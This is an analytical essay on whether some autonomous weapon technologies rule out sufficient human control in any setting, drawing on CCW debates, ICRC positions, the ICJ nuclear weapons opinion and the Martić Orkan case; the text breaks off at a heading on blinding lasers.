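# Whether some weapon technologies rule out sufficient human control in any setting

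## Autonomous weapons and what is meant by human control over them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. Engaging a target means applying force to it, usually by firing or exploding. Such weapons already exist, and some are decades old. The debate is about how much control people must keep over the force these weapons apply. Most proposals rely on context-dependent assessment, which considers a weapon together with the people and procedures around it and the place where an armed force means to use it. A less common proposal is that some weapons would fail this assessment everywhere, however carefully they were used. If such weapons exist, they are a reason for a categorical limit, a rule that forbids a type of weapon in all circumstances; otherwise, a categorical limit would need some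 other justification.

States debate this issue mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts or bans weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others, but none yet covers autonomous weapons. The CCW has 128 parties, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026), and they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts that the parties began informal meetings in 2014 and set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016. Any party may take part in the group. In September 2026 it adopted a non-binding set of elements for a possible instrument, and in November the treaty's Review Conference gave it two more years, Anews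 reported, without settling whether the instrument will be legally binding.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on what it does and has little to do with how sophisticated it is. The Pentagon's directive, as summarised by the Congressional Research Service (2026), covers weapon systems that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a ...". *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, applies almost the same test. It adds that the technology may be rudimentary and need not involve artificial intelligence. The expert group's working draft, *Rolling text* (2025), adds "identify" before "select" and "engage".

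The Phalanx is a gun that warships carry to shoot down incoming missiles. According to Sari (2026), a University of Exeter working paper, it entered service in 1980 and searches, tracks, fires and checks for a kill with no operator input during the engagement. A loitering munition is a flying warhead that circles over an area. With some kinds, an operator chooses the target; others search for, say, armoured vehicles of a certain type and dive on one when their sensors detect it. A mine also meets the definition, because a soldier arms it and leaves, and whatever presses on it later sets it off. The ICRC therefore treats mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. The expert group's draft left open whether to exclude some types of system, so a treaty definition could be narrower.

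The definition excludes a missile that homes in on a target its operator has picked, a drone that someone flies and fires by remote control, and software that only recommends targets to a person.

Autonomous weapons are harder to distinguish from other weapons when the operator picks a group of targets. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, addressed this case in September 2026, according to an automatic, unofficial United Nations transcript. Under the understanding he put on record, if the people planning an attack have selected a particular enemy formation, they have chosen the targets. If they have named only a class of objects and the system determines which members of it to strike, the system counts as autonomous. He also said that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for. Whether a weapon is autonomous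 therefore depends on the weapon itself, but it does not follow that the adequacy of human control over it depends only on the weapon.

### Target profiles, and what the user cannot know

An autonomous weapon has a target profile rather than a list of particular things to hit. The profile is the sensor data or pattern that the weapon treats as indicating a target. For a mine, it may be just a weight. For a loitering munition, it might combine the shape of a type of military vehicle with its infrared or radar signature, and for a gun that defends a ship, it might be something like the speed and direction of an approaching object.

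People decide a good deal when they write these profiles. *Target Selection by Machines*, from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point, lists tasks that humans perform before launch: they choose the criteria that define a category of targets, construct the profile, and set how confident a match must be. These choices do not settle which particular objects will be attacked.

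Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition to search a valley for two hours for anything that matches the profile of one model of enemy armoured vehicle. She knows what kind of target she is attacking, but not which vehicle, if any, will match the profile, when and where it will be struck, or who will be standing next to it. The Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* adds that she may never learn why the system struck when it did. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, traces all of these uncertainties to the fact that the weapon's surroundings trigger the strike. With an ordinary rifle or guided bomb, a person picks the target and the moment.

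An autonomous weapon may mistake one object for another, as when a tractor gives off roughly the heat of an armoured vehicle, or it may work exactly as its makers intended while the situation around it changes. Boulanin and colleagues point out that even a weapon with fixed rules of the form "if x happens, do y" has effects that are hard to foresee, because they depend on circumstances at the time of the strike. For example, soldiers may leave a house, which then stops being a lawful target, or civilians may walk up to a parked tank. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) similarly distinguished predicting what a system will do from predicting the consequences, and better engineering mostly helps with the first.

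How much this ignorance matters varies greatly with the setting. The crew of a ship that switches on its missile defences far from shore does not know which missile the gun will hit, and has no reason to care. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent or kept out, and almost always with a human supervisor who can intervene. It names mines as the exception, since armies have used them with far fewer restrictions and with humanitarian consequences it calls unacceptable. It also says militaries are loosening the limits on where they use the newer systems and on what they target.

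### The rules an attack must satisfy

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon. Most of the debate concerns three of its rules.

- Distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives, and never at other civilians or civilian objects.
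- Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target when the incidental harm it may be expected to cause civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- Precautions in attack oblige those who plan and carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that keep civilian harm to a minimum, and to call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

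These duties fall on people and require assessments that are hard to reduce to sensor readings. Boulanin and colleagues consider proportionality the clearest example. Nobody can put an agreed number on expected civilian harm or military advantage, and there is no common unit for comparing them.

Because nobody intervenes after the weapon is activated, any human assessment has to come before then. The ICRC concludes that the attack begins at activation, and that the commander must be able to judge in advance the lawfulness of every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and for as long as it stays active. Some lawyers hold that the attack begins later, when the system detects or selects a target. The ICRC's reading is more demanding because it makes the commander answerable at activation for every foreseeable change while the weapon is active. It also explains why so many proposals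 try to shorten that period.

Experts at a 2019 workshop that informed the Boulanin study disagreed about whether better technology could eventually overcome these difficulties. Some thought it could, so that users would need to exercise less control as weapons improved. Others thought the law requires human judgement about the context of an attack, no matter how good the machine becomes. They agreed on the kinds of control that users should exercise at a minimum, which suggests that they disagree more about future weapons than about those now in service.

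### Control, judgement and approval

Diplomatic texts tend to treat "human judgement and control" as a single idea, but a person can have either without the other. Judgement is a person's assessment of a situation, such as whether a building is a military objective or whether the likely harm to people nearby is too great. Control is the ability to make the weapon's effects match that person's decision by directing, confining or stopping the weapon.

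The commander in the valley may exercise careful judgement at launch but lack control afterwards, because she cannot recall the munition if a column of refugees comes down the road. An operator with a working abort switch has some control, but a dot on a screen and two seconds to think provide very little basis for judgement.

Governments have chosen deliberately between "judgement" and "control". In 2014 UNIDIR, which describes judgement as the "more passive" notion, compared two national policies. The American policy required designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The British policy said that the operation of weapon systems would always be under human control. The American wording appears easier to satisfy, since a commander can exercise judgement only once, before launch.

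A person can approve each shot without exercising control or judgement. Military writers often describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop". In the American usage that the Congressional Research Service reports, a person who selects the targets is in the loop, a person who monitors the weapon and can halt it is on the loop, and a person is out of the loop if the weapon needs neither. These terms describe the person's place in the process but not what that person knows. Someone who approves a machine's suggestions every few seconds is in the loop, but may be exercising no real judgement.

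People can also exert a lot of control without approving each shot. Boulanin and colleagues describe three kinds of measures. Users can control the weapon's parameters, meaning the types of target, the duration, the area and the fail-safes. They can control the environment, for instance by using the weapon only where there are no civilians. And they can supervise the weapon and step in. Only supervision requires someone to watch the weapon. Many of these measures are part of what can be called the operational structure, which is everything around the weapon that shapes its use: command, planning, training, supervision, and limits on area, time and targets.

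Supporters and opponents of a binding treaty agree more on human control than the tone of the debate suggests. Turkey, which opposes a treaty, told the expert group in September 2026 that references to control and judgement should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase of use, according to the United Nations transcript. The ICRC, which wants a binding treaty with prohibitions, would also permit some autonomous weapons under strict limits and supervision, without requiring a person to approve each strike.

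### The quarrel over the adjective

If human control comes in degrees, someone has to say how much is enough. People have tried to do so by adding an adjective, and the best-known result is "meaningful human control". UNIDIR credits the phrase to Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation named after the treaty article that obliges states to review new weapons. The organisation meant control over individual attacks. Others took up the phrase without specifying this, and it became unclear whether humans were meant to control the attack, the weapon, or only its targeting functions.

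UNIDIR also objected that "meaningful" is subjective. One reader may take it to mean enough time to override the weapon, while another might accept a reliable design. A strict reading has a drawback too, since large numbers of existing and uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of minimum standards proposed in 2014, according to Paul Scharre, an American analyst whom UNIDIR cites. Still, a vague term may be usable. UNIDIR noted that the law of war already uses terms such as "unnecessary suffering" that no treaty defines.

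The expert group's 2025 draft used "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and delegations were still arguing about what that meant in September, as Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reported. Boulanin and colleagues think the various labels express the same concern, and that the real differences are over how and when people should exercise control. That seems right about the concern, but it understates how much the choice of adjective matters. "Context-appropriate" implies that the required amount of control changes with the setting, which makes it awkward to say that a weapon falls short in every setting. "Appropriate" also leaves open who decides. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory talks, Russia's delegate said that states should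 choose the specific forms and methods of control for themselves. "Meaningful" suggests a minimum, and campaigners have used it that way, arguing for a ban on the ground that people cannot exercise meaningful control over autonomous weapons.

"Sufficient human control" is the plainest of the candidate terms. It means the level of control below which using a weapon is unacceptable, without specifying what that level is or whether it depends on the setting.

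In a 2017 discussion paper, the organisation Article 36 raised the question of whether such a threshold could ever exclude a weapon outright. Simple cases support both answers. If a user sends a loitering munition to search an empty stretch of sea for warships for twenty minutes, she can foresee nearly everything it might strike. If she sends the same munition over a town for a day, she can foresee very little. The hardware has not changed, so the shortfall in control appears to come from the use. But if no user could foresee a weapon's behaviour even over the empty sea, neither moving it elsewhere nor training the crew better would help, and the shortfall may come from the weapon itself.

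## What it means to say that no operational structure could supply enough control

In *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), the organisation Article 36 proposed that states review each new weapon together with the operational structures in which they mean to use it. It added that some technology might still not allow the necessary human control "regardless of the wider operational structures". It gave no example of such a technology and conceded that its framework draws no clear line between sufficient and insufficient control, so the claim needs to be spelled out before anyone can test it.

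### The claim and what would refute it

Let T be a technology, S an operational structure, and C(T, S) the amount of control people have over T when they use it within S. Because S includes limits on area, time and targets, it also fixes the place of use. Let c be the threshold for sufficient human control. The claim about T is then:

*for every S in the set Σ, C(T, S) < c*

Here Σ is the set of structures that count, and most of the disagreement turns out to be about what belongs in it.

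A single operational structure that brings control up to the required level, c, would refute the claim that no structure could supply enough control over the technology T. Defenders of the claim cannot prove it by checking structures one by one, because the number of possible structures is unlimited. They have to identify something about T that no structure could alter or make up for.

Σ cannot include every conceivable arrangement, or the claim would be false of all weapons, because an army can keep any weapon locked in a warehouse, where it poses no problem of control. An army that switches off the autonomous mode and has an operator pick each target is no longer using T. Article 36 treats changes of this kind as producing a different system. For example, if an army reconfigures a human-directed drone to take targeting instructions from a separate computer, the whole system needs a new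 review. T therefore has to mean a particular configuration of hardware and software that is activated and selects its own targets.

The notation also relies on two unstated assumptions. One is that control is a single quantity. Article 36 lists four areas through which people exercise it: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human judgement with a chance to intervene; and accountability. If strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, a careful operational structure can provide enough control even when the technology is poor. The organisation seems to accept this when it suggests that a system with broad target profiles might need a smaller area and a shorter time of operation than one with narrow profiles. Boulanin and colleagues also describe measures that "reduce or compensate for" unpredictability. But if each area has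 its own minimum, a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict falls short whatever its users do about the other three. The two views lead to different conclusions about such a weapon, and saying that control "depends on context" does not settle which is right.

The other assumption is that c, the required level of control, stays fixed. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), which defends autonomous weapons against the claim that they are inherently unlawful, argues that commanders may sometimes use even highly limited systems when failure would lead to operational or strategic calamity. If the required level falls as the stakes rise, almost any weapon could meet it in a desperate enough battle. Anyone who says that a weapon fails everywhere therefore needs a minimum level of control that military need does not lower. The law has some limits of this kind, such as the ban on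 aiming at civilians, which holds however great the military advantage.

### Three readings of "no operational structure"

On the strictest reading, Σ contains every physically possible structure, however pointless, and the claim is that none of them could supply enough control. *Out of the loop*, a 2013 article in the Harvard National Security Journal, applies a similar test to the lawfulness of weapons. It holds that a weapon is unlawful in itself only if forces can never use it without placing civilians at excessive risk. Its example is the Scud, the ballistic missile that Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1990–91. The Scud was too inaccurate to hit a military objective inside a city reliably, so firing it at cities was unlawful. But Iraq could have fired it at troops in open desert, and some Scuds did strike very large military installations without seriously endangering civilians, so the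 article concludes that the missile itself was lawful. By the same reasoning, even an autonomous weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians passes the test, since a force could use it against tanks in a remote desert or warships far from any shipping route.

A more practical reading of the claim is that no *useful* structure could supply enough control, where a useful structure is one in which the weapon would still be worth having. Suppose a weapon were safe only for ten seconds at a time, inside a fenced area a hundred metres across, with one supervisor for each munition. Such a structure is possible, but no army would buy a weapon to use that way. Whether the claim is true then depends partly on military judgement, which changes with the enemy, the terrain and the price of the alternatives. A state that wants the weapon also has a reason to call it useful under strict limits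 before buying it, and to find the limits too strict afterwards. The desert and high-seas examples still count against the claim on this reading, because armed forces want to hit tanks and warships.

The ICRC also disregards contrived settings. In its account of the ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons, a weapon must be capable of lawful use in "all of the normal or expected circumstances". Read literally, this test is stricter than asking whether a useful operational structure exists, because a weapon would fail if it could not be used lawfully in even one normal setting.

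Finally, someone can concede that a safe and useful structure exists and still argue for a ban, on the ground that armed forces would not keep to it. This is the claim that there is *no lasting structure*. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) argues this way. It grants that one can almost always describe a hypothetical situation in which a widely condemned weapon might comply with the law. Before states agreed a treaty against cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area, proponents of these weapons gave the example of a lone military target in an unpopulated desert. But armed forces used them widely in populated areas, for example in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006.

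That is good evidence about cluster munitions, but it applies poorly to weapons whose limits suit their users, such as the Goalkeeper, a naval gun similar to the Phalanx. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, report that navies use its autonomous mode only in open waters against high-speed missiles. They would gain nothing by using that mode in a crowded harbour. But users who have promised to confine a loitering munition to the desert would gain by breaking that promise if the enemy moved its tanks into a town, because the munition can fly there just as well.

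Bans erode too. Tollefsen and Evans note in *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare?* that five parties to the convention against anti-personnel mines have submitted withdrawals and that at least one more has taken steps to "suspend" it. The fair comparison is therefore between how restrictions erode and how bans erode, and mines offer some evidence on both. States restricted mines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996. A year later, most states decided this was not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them. The ICRC reports a vast decrease in mine victims since then. Clearance work and the end of several wars must also have helped, but the record gives little reason to think that restrictions would have done as well.

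An argument from erosion is about how armed forces behave. If it succeeds, it justifies a categorical limit, but it doesn't show that users lack control over the weapon when they use it as promised.

### A weapon released over empty sea

The obvious counterexample to the claim that no possible operational structure could supply enough control is a brief release where there is nobody to hurt. A crew could take a weapon that selects targets so erratically that no one can predict what it will attack, and release it for ten seconds over a stretch of ocean with no ship, aircraft or swimmer within its range. If this structure supplies sufficient control, the claim is false for this weapon, and probably for nearly every other weapon too.

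A crew that confines a weapon to ten seconds of flight over empty sea arguably has control of it, since confining a weapon is one way of controlling it. The crew decides that the weapon will harm nobody, and that is what happens. But the crew can confine it only because some of its features are predictable, namely its fuel, speed, warhead size and shut-off timer. If the weapon might fly past its boundary or fail to switch off, the plan for ten seconds over empty sea would offer no assurance. States addressed a version of this problem in 1907, when a convention on contact mines at sea, which the ICRC cites as a precedent, required mines to become harmless once their users lost control over them.

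One could also argue that the crew has only removed everyone the weapon could harm. If a fishing boat entered the area, a crew that controlled the weapon could call it back or steer it away from the boat, or would at least have known beforehand how it would respond. This crew can do none of these things. The good outcome depended on the boat's absence, and the weapon is as erratic as it was before. The ICRC describes the use of a weapon whose output nobody can understand, predict or explain as tantamount to blind firing, and emptying the area does not change that.

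Published lists of control measures do not settle whether using a weapon only where there are no civilians counts as human control. Boulanin and colleagues say it does. In its position on autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2022) listed two separate restrictions: limits on duration, area and scale, "including to enable human judgement and control", and limits on the situations of use, such as the absence of civilians. That wording suggests that keeping a weapon away from civilians is different from controlling it. The ICRC's 2026 paper makes the distinction less clear, because it says both kinds of limit help the user assess whether a strike will be lawful.

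Now suppose the area contains one enemy warship and nothing else. The weapon can hit only that ship or water, so the commander has chosen the target by choosing the area. This seems to give the commander real control over who is struck, though not over when or whether the weapon strikes. That control lasts only while the situation stays the same. A warship can surrender by lowering its flag, as *Bombs, Bots* points out, and a weapon that does not recognise the signal may sink it anyway. Shipwrecked sailors are also protected, so an area without civilians may still contain people whom it is unlawful to attack.

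The empty-sea example therefore refutes the strict reading if the claim is that the weapon would cause unacceptable harm in every operational structure. If the claim is about control, the example works only for those who accept that keeping people away from a weapon is a way of controlling it. Their position is simpler, but they must also accept that a crew can control a weapon while having no idea what it will do next.

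### Control as a relation between people, technology and context

Van Diggelen and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, write that an inspector cannot tell whether there is meaningful human control by examining a weapon, in the way that one can detect an illegal substance in a chemical weapon. They call such control a "relational property between humans, technology, and context".

People also spread control over time. They exercise prior control before a moral problem arises, for instance by setting limits during mission planning, and real-time control while it is happening. Prior control gives them time to think, but the further ahead they decide, the less accurate their information about the situation is. With real-time control, they can draw on current information but may have no time to use it. Whether a weapon is under control therefore depends on what its users could foresee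 beforehand and what they can still change.

They therefore argue for restricting autonomy in specified contexts. Armies might use armed land robots on open battlefields, for example, but not in cities, where civilians are more likely to be. Banning a technology altogether would also give up its benefits, which they suggest could itself be immoral. They ask whether it is right to expose soldiers to direct fire because a robot could not meet the standard under all possible conditions.

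Even if control is never a property of the weapon alone, a weapon's design could still rule out sufficient control in every setting. Whether a key fits depends on the lock as well as the key, yet a key filed smooth will open no ordinary lock, and you can tell this from the key alone. Van Diggelen and colleagues accept the equivalent for weapons. They call the set of conditions in which a system, given its design, will operate in a morally acceptable way its "moral operational design domain". For some systems this set may be empty, because no context or way of using them would be acceptable, and that "boils down to banning the system altogether". They say this is true of systems that can do much harm and are too unpredictable for people to keep under meaningful control.

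This shows that a relational view is compatible with a ban, but the authors give no example of a weapon to ban when they make this claim. Their set also consists of *morally acceptable* conditions, which may differ from the conditions in which people have sufficient control. A weapon's capacity for harm affects moral acceptability more directly than it affects control. If two weapons behave equally erratically and one has a much larger warhead, people have no more control over the smaller one, but the larger one is easier to condemn. Ten seconds of operation over the empty sea would also seem to belong in the set, unless the authors mean to exclude uses with no military purpose. Their argument therefore gives better support to the claim that no useful operational structure could supply enough control than to the claim that no possible structure could.

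*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* starts from a similar view of context but opposes blanket bans on existing or near-future autonomous weapons, at least when the bans are based on the principle of distinction. It argues that the question is whether a system is predictable enough for a particular mission, and that less predictable systems will have fewer permissible uses. This is closer to the Dutch position than the conclusions suggest, because the article's general principle leaves open that a system could be so unpredictable that it has no permissible uses. The disagreement is over whether anyone has built, or is about to build, such a weapon.

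### What limits on area and time can achieve

A calculation shows why limits on area and time are so attractive, and what they require. The figures are illustrative and describe no actual weapon. Suppose that a weapon searches for armoured vehicles in a place with civilian traffic, and that its error rate is the share of observed civilian vehicles that it wrongly attacks. Then:

*expected wrongful engagements = civilian vehicles observed per km² per hour × area × hours × error rate*

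With 20 vehicles per km² per hour and an error rate of 0.5%, a 15-minute search of 2 km² involves 10 observations and an expected 0.05 wrongful engagements. If the errors are independent, the chance that the weapon strikes any civilian vehicle is about one in twenty. A 24-hour search of 100 km² involves 48,000 observations and an expected 240 wrongful engagements. The weapon is the same in both cases, so the 4,800-fold difference comes entirely from the operational structure. If control meant keeping the expected number of wrongful engagements low, the example would be a strong argument for judging weapons only in context.

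But the calculation uses an error rate that somebody has measured. Test results may not carry over to battle, where the ICRC expects hacking, spoofing, enemy deception and unforeseen interactions with other systems to make autonomous weapons less reliable. With a system that learns in use, the rate may even change after activation. Here is the same calculation for several possible error rates:

| Error rate | 2 km² for 15 minutes | 100 km² for 24 hours | Any area and time, no civilian vehicles |
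|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.05 | 240 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 2,400 | 0 |
| 50% | 5 | 24,000 | 0 |
| 100% | 10 | 48,000 | 0 |

A commander who does not know which row applies can no longer work out the expected number of wrongful strikes. She knows only that it will not exceed 10 in the smaller search, which is the number if the weapon attacks on every observation of a civilian vehicle. Limits on area and time then give her no known bound below this worst case, and if she cannot rely on the weapon to stay inside the area or to stop on time, she loses even that bound. In the last column, the expected number is zero at any error rate because there are no observations of civilian vehicles. When the error rate is unknown, preventing wrongful strikes therefore depends almost entirely on civilians being absent and on the weapon staying where they are absent.

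Limiting the number of shots also helps. The search munition that Jacques models in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* is expended when it attacks. A commander who releases six of them can therefore cause at most six wrongful engagements, whatever the error rate, although one explosion may kill many people. Reaching the 240 in the large search would require a very large swarm or a platform that reloads. This cap is useful because it holds even if nobody understands how the weapon selects targets, but it does not help ensure that any of the six strikes the right target.

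### Why low expected harm is not control

The expected number is an average, and very different risks can have the same average. In the small search, 0.05 could come from independent mistakes, each affecting one vehicle. It could also come from a software flaw that appears on one day in 200, when the low sun makes every vehicle look armoured and the weapon attacks all ten. A commander who knew of the flaw could keep the weapon grounded at that hour, but could not learn of the flaw from the average alone.

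The count also omits some of the reasons people want control. A weapon may hit no civilian vehicles and still widen a war by sinking a neutral state's frigate.

*Bombs, Bots* separates harm from control with a case in which the less harmful weapon is also under less human control. An enemy command centre in a city contains military staff and five to ten civilians. The attacker can use a precision-guided bomb, which will kill everyone inside, or a small armed drone that recognises combat dress and, less reliably, weapons. By the article's estimate, the drone will kill every soldier and three to five civilians, because it will mistake things like mops and telephone receivers for guns. *Bombs, Bots* concludes that the law would require the attacker to choose the drone.

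The drone is plainly better on expected harm, but it is less clear that the attacker has more control over it. With the bomb, she decides to destroy the building and accepts the death of everyone inside, and that is what happens. With the drone, whether a cleaner lives depends on what he is holding when the camera detects him. According to the article, she is attacking the command centre in either case, and the drone's mistakes are predictable to her and follow from her choice. That is a fair answer for a drone with known faults, but it would not work for one whose error rate nobody knew, even if that drone happened to kill fewer people.

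## Weapons that existing law treats as unlawful in every use

International humanitarian law separates weapons that are unlawful in themselves from unlawful uses of lawful weapons. A soldier who shoots a prisoner with a rifle commits a war crime, but rifles remain lawful. A weapon that is unlawful in itself is unlawful no matter who fires it, where, or at what. A commander who is about to misuse a lawful weapon must call off the attack but may keep the weapon for later ones. If the weapon itself is unlawful, the state must keep it out of its arsenal, and states review new weapons partly to identify unlawful ones early.

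Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that also teaches the law of war, notes that modern law bans few weapons under all circumstances. These weapons are the closest parallel in existing law to a technology that rules out sufficient human control in any setting. A weapon can be unlawful under a treaty written for it or under one of two general rules. The first rule forbids weapons that by their nature cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. The second, which is more relevant to human control, forbids weapons that are by nature indiscriminate.

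### An aiming test and an effects test

Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects the victims of international armed conflicts, defines three kinds of indiscriminate attack: those not aimed at a specific military objective, those using a means of combat that cannot be directed at one, and those using a means of combat whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Although the article is about attacks, lawyers have drawn tests for weapons from the last two kinds, which can be called the aiming test and the effects test. Rule 71 of the ICRC's study of customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whichever treaties they have joined, forbids weapons that are by nature indiscriminate, which the ICRC takes to mean weapons that fail either test.

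Biological weapons are the standard example of weapons that fail the effects test. Even if an army released a germ directly over an enemy barracks, infected soldiers could spread it to civilians. In the words of the ICRC's *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks*, the effects "escape from the control of the launcher".

The effects test has a weaker legal basis than the aiming test, although that wording makes it sound like a rule about human control. The same commentary derives Rule 71 from the aiming test alone. It says that the effects test rests on a logical argument that "begs the question" of what limits the law requires, and that in practice states have had in mind weapons whose effects are uncontrollable in time and space. The CCW's parties left the effects test out when they wrote the definition of an indiscriminate attack into their mine protocols. The effects test also concerns what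 a weapon does after release, whereas concerns about autonomous weapons are mostly about how they select targets.

The aiming test's phrase "directed at" a specific objective must be loose enough to cover a user who chooses the kind of target and the place but leaves the particular object to a sensor. If it required the user to pick out the particular object, a commander who sends a loitering munition to look for armoured vehicles would not meet the test. Every autonomous weapon would then be unlawful in itself, including the guns that protect warships from missiles, and so would every mine. Customary law does not treat mines that way. *Landmines (Rules 81–83)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) sets out Rule 81, which requires armed forces that use landmines to take "particular care" to minimise their indiscriminate effects. That requirement would make little sense if every use of mines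 were already unlawful.

The ICRC would still exclude the opaque weapons whose use it likens to blind firing. In its October 2025 position paper, it said that their opacity makes them indiscriminate by nature, because nobody can direct a weapon they cannot predict. In a shorter paper in March 2026, it said that opacity "potentially" makes them indiscriminate by nature. The more cautious wording is easier to defend, since no international court has yet ruled on the argument.

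### The Nuclear Weapons opinion

The International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) is the best-known attempt to apply these rules to a whole class of weapon. The United Nations General Assembly had asked the Court whether international law permitted the threat or use of nuclear weapons "in any circumstance". The Court held that states must never use weapons that cannot distinguish between civilian and military targets, and it called the principles behind this rule "intransgressible".

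The Court then had to decide whether nuclear weapons are such weapons. Britain argued that the results of using them would vary enormously, citing a low-yield weapon used against warships on the high seas or troops in a sparsely populated area. The Court was not persuaded, observing that none of the states defending limited use had specified the circumstances that would justify it, or shown that it would not escalate into all-out use. It found the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with the law of war, but said it lacked the basis to conclude with certainty that every use would be unlawful. The judges split seven to seven on the finding that use would generally be unlawful, and the President's casting vote carried it. That finding gave no definite answer for an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake.

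Britain's example of a nuclear strike on warships on the high seas resembles the empty-sea example from the debate over autonomous weapons, but with a much larger warhead. The defenders of nuclear weapons could not describe a lawful use in detail, but the Court still would not say that none existed. The claim that every possible use would be unlawful did not succeed against nuclear weapons, so it will be hard to establish for a munition that carries a few kilograms of explosive.

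The opinion is less useful on the question of human control. Governments guard the decision to use nuclear weapons more closely than any other military decision, and a person chooses the target and the time. These weapons are objectionable because their effects are too large and last too long, however carefully someone has chosen the target.

### The rockets fired at Zagreb

Courts seldom have to decide whether a conventional weapon is indiscriminate. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the United Nations court for crimes committed in the wars of the 1990s, had to do so for the Orkan, an unguided artillery rocket. On 2 and 3 May 1995, Serb forces in Croatia fired Orkans at Zagreb, the capital, on the orders of Milan Martić, president of a breakaway Serb territory. The rockets carried cluster warheads, which scatter hundreds of bomblets.

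The judges first reviewed the charges in 1996, in a decision reprinted in the ICRC's casebook. No rule at the time forbade cluster bombs as such, so the judges examined the facts of the attack. The rocket was inaccurate, it landed with no military objectives nearby, and Martić had indicated that he meant to attack the city itself. The judges concluded that Martić had used the rocket to terrorise civilians.

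Martić maintained at trial that the attack was aimed only at military targets and that he had not known what the bomblets could do to civilians, according to Quimbee's *Prosecutor v. Milan Martić*, a case summary for law students. The court heard a military expert, Lieutenant Colonel Poje, who had been asked to assess the rocket launcher and its effect on Zagreb, according to the ICTY transcript. In its June 2007 judgment, the trial chamber found that the Orkan had a maximum range of 50 kilometres and that the crews had fired from about that distance. At that range, a rocket can land about a kilometre off in any direction, and its bomblets cover roughly two hectares. A circle with a radius of one kilometre covers 314 hectares. If rockets fell evenly across it, which is a simplification, a building at the centre would be within the area covered by bomblets from about one rocket in 150.

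The chamber therefore considered it irrelevant whether there were military targets in Zagreb, since the gunners could not have hit them except by luck. It found the Orkan incapable of hitting specific targets "by virtue of its characteristics and the firing range in this specific instance", a finding that depends on both the weapon and how it was used. The chamber also called the Orkan "an indiscriminate weapon", but in a sentence that went on to describe its use in densely populated areas. The judges did not need to decide, and did not decide, whether an army could lawfully fire an Orkan from 20 kilometres at troops in open country. Their finding therefore supports judging weapons in context more than it supports the idea that some weapons are unlawful in every use.

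They also inferred Martić's intent from the weapon's inaccuracy. According to the extract of the judgment in a filing at the International Court of Justice (2018), they reasoned from the nature of the rocket and his knowledge of its effects that he had wilfully made the civilian population the object of the attack.

Martić's forces had a good deal of control in the everyday sense. They chose the city, the day and the number of rockets, and the rockets performed as expected. *Unacceptable Risk* (2015), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, calls the Orkan "an indiscriminate weapon with predictable effects". An attack can therefore be unlawful even if the commander can predict how far the weapon will stray, and in this case that predictability helped to convict Martić. A commander deciding whether to launch an autonomous weapon likewise needs a measured error rate, but that rate is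 not enough to determine whether the launch is lawful.

### Why few weapons fail everywhere

A weapon that fails the aiming test in a city will usually pass it somewhere else. The inaccurate Scud missile, for example, can be lawful in a desert, because a rocket that strays by a kilometre endangers only soldiers if there are only soldiers for several kilometres around. Choosing a remote location helps much less when a weapon's effects spread. If an army releases a contagious germ in an empty desert, a single infected person who reaches a town can still start an epidemic there.

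An autonomous weapon that selects targets erratically but reliably stays within its area and switches off on time resembles the Orkan. One that its users cannot confine is more like the germ, because choosing where to use it does not reliably limit where it does harm. On the strictest reading of the tests, then, an autonomous weapon's failure to stay within set limits would be a better reason to call it unlawful in itself than its failure to recognize targets. The ICRC's test would rule out more weapons because it considers normal or expected circumstances, and few armies buy loitering munitions to use over empty seas.

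In most cases, the state that wants a weapon decides whether it passes these tests, and courts become involved only after somebody has used it. States have therefore written separate treaties for particular weapons. The ICRC stresses that these treaties cover both weapons that could never be used lawfully and weapons that states judged too harmful for their military value, so a treaty ban does not prove that a weapon fails the tests in every setting.

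### Blinding lasers

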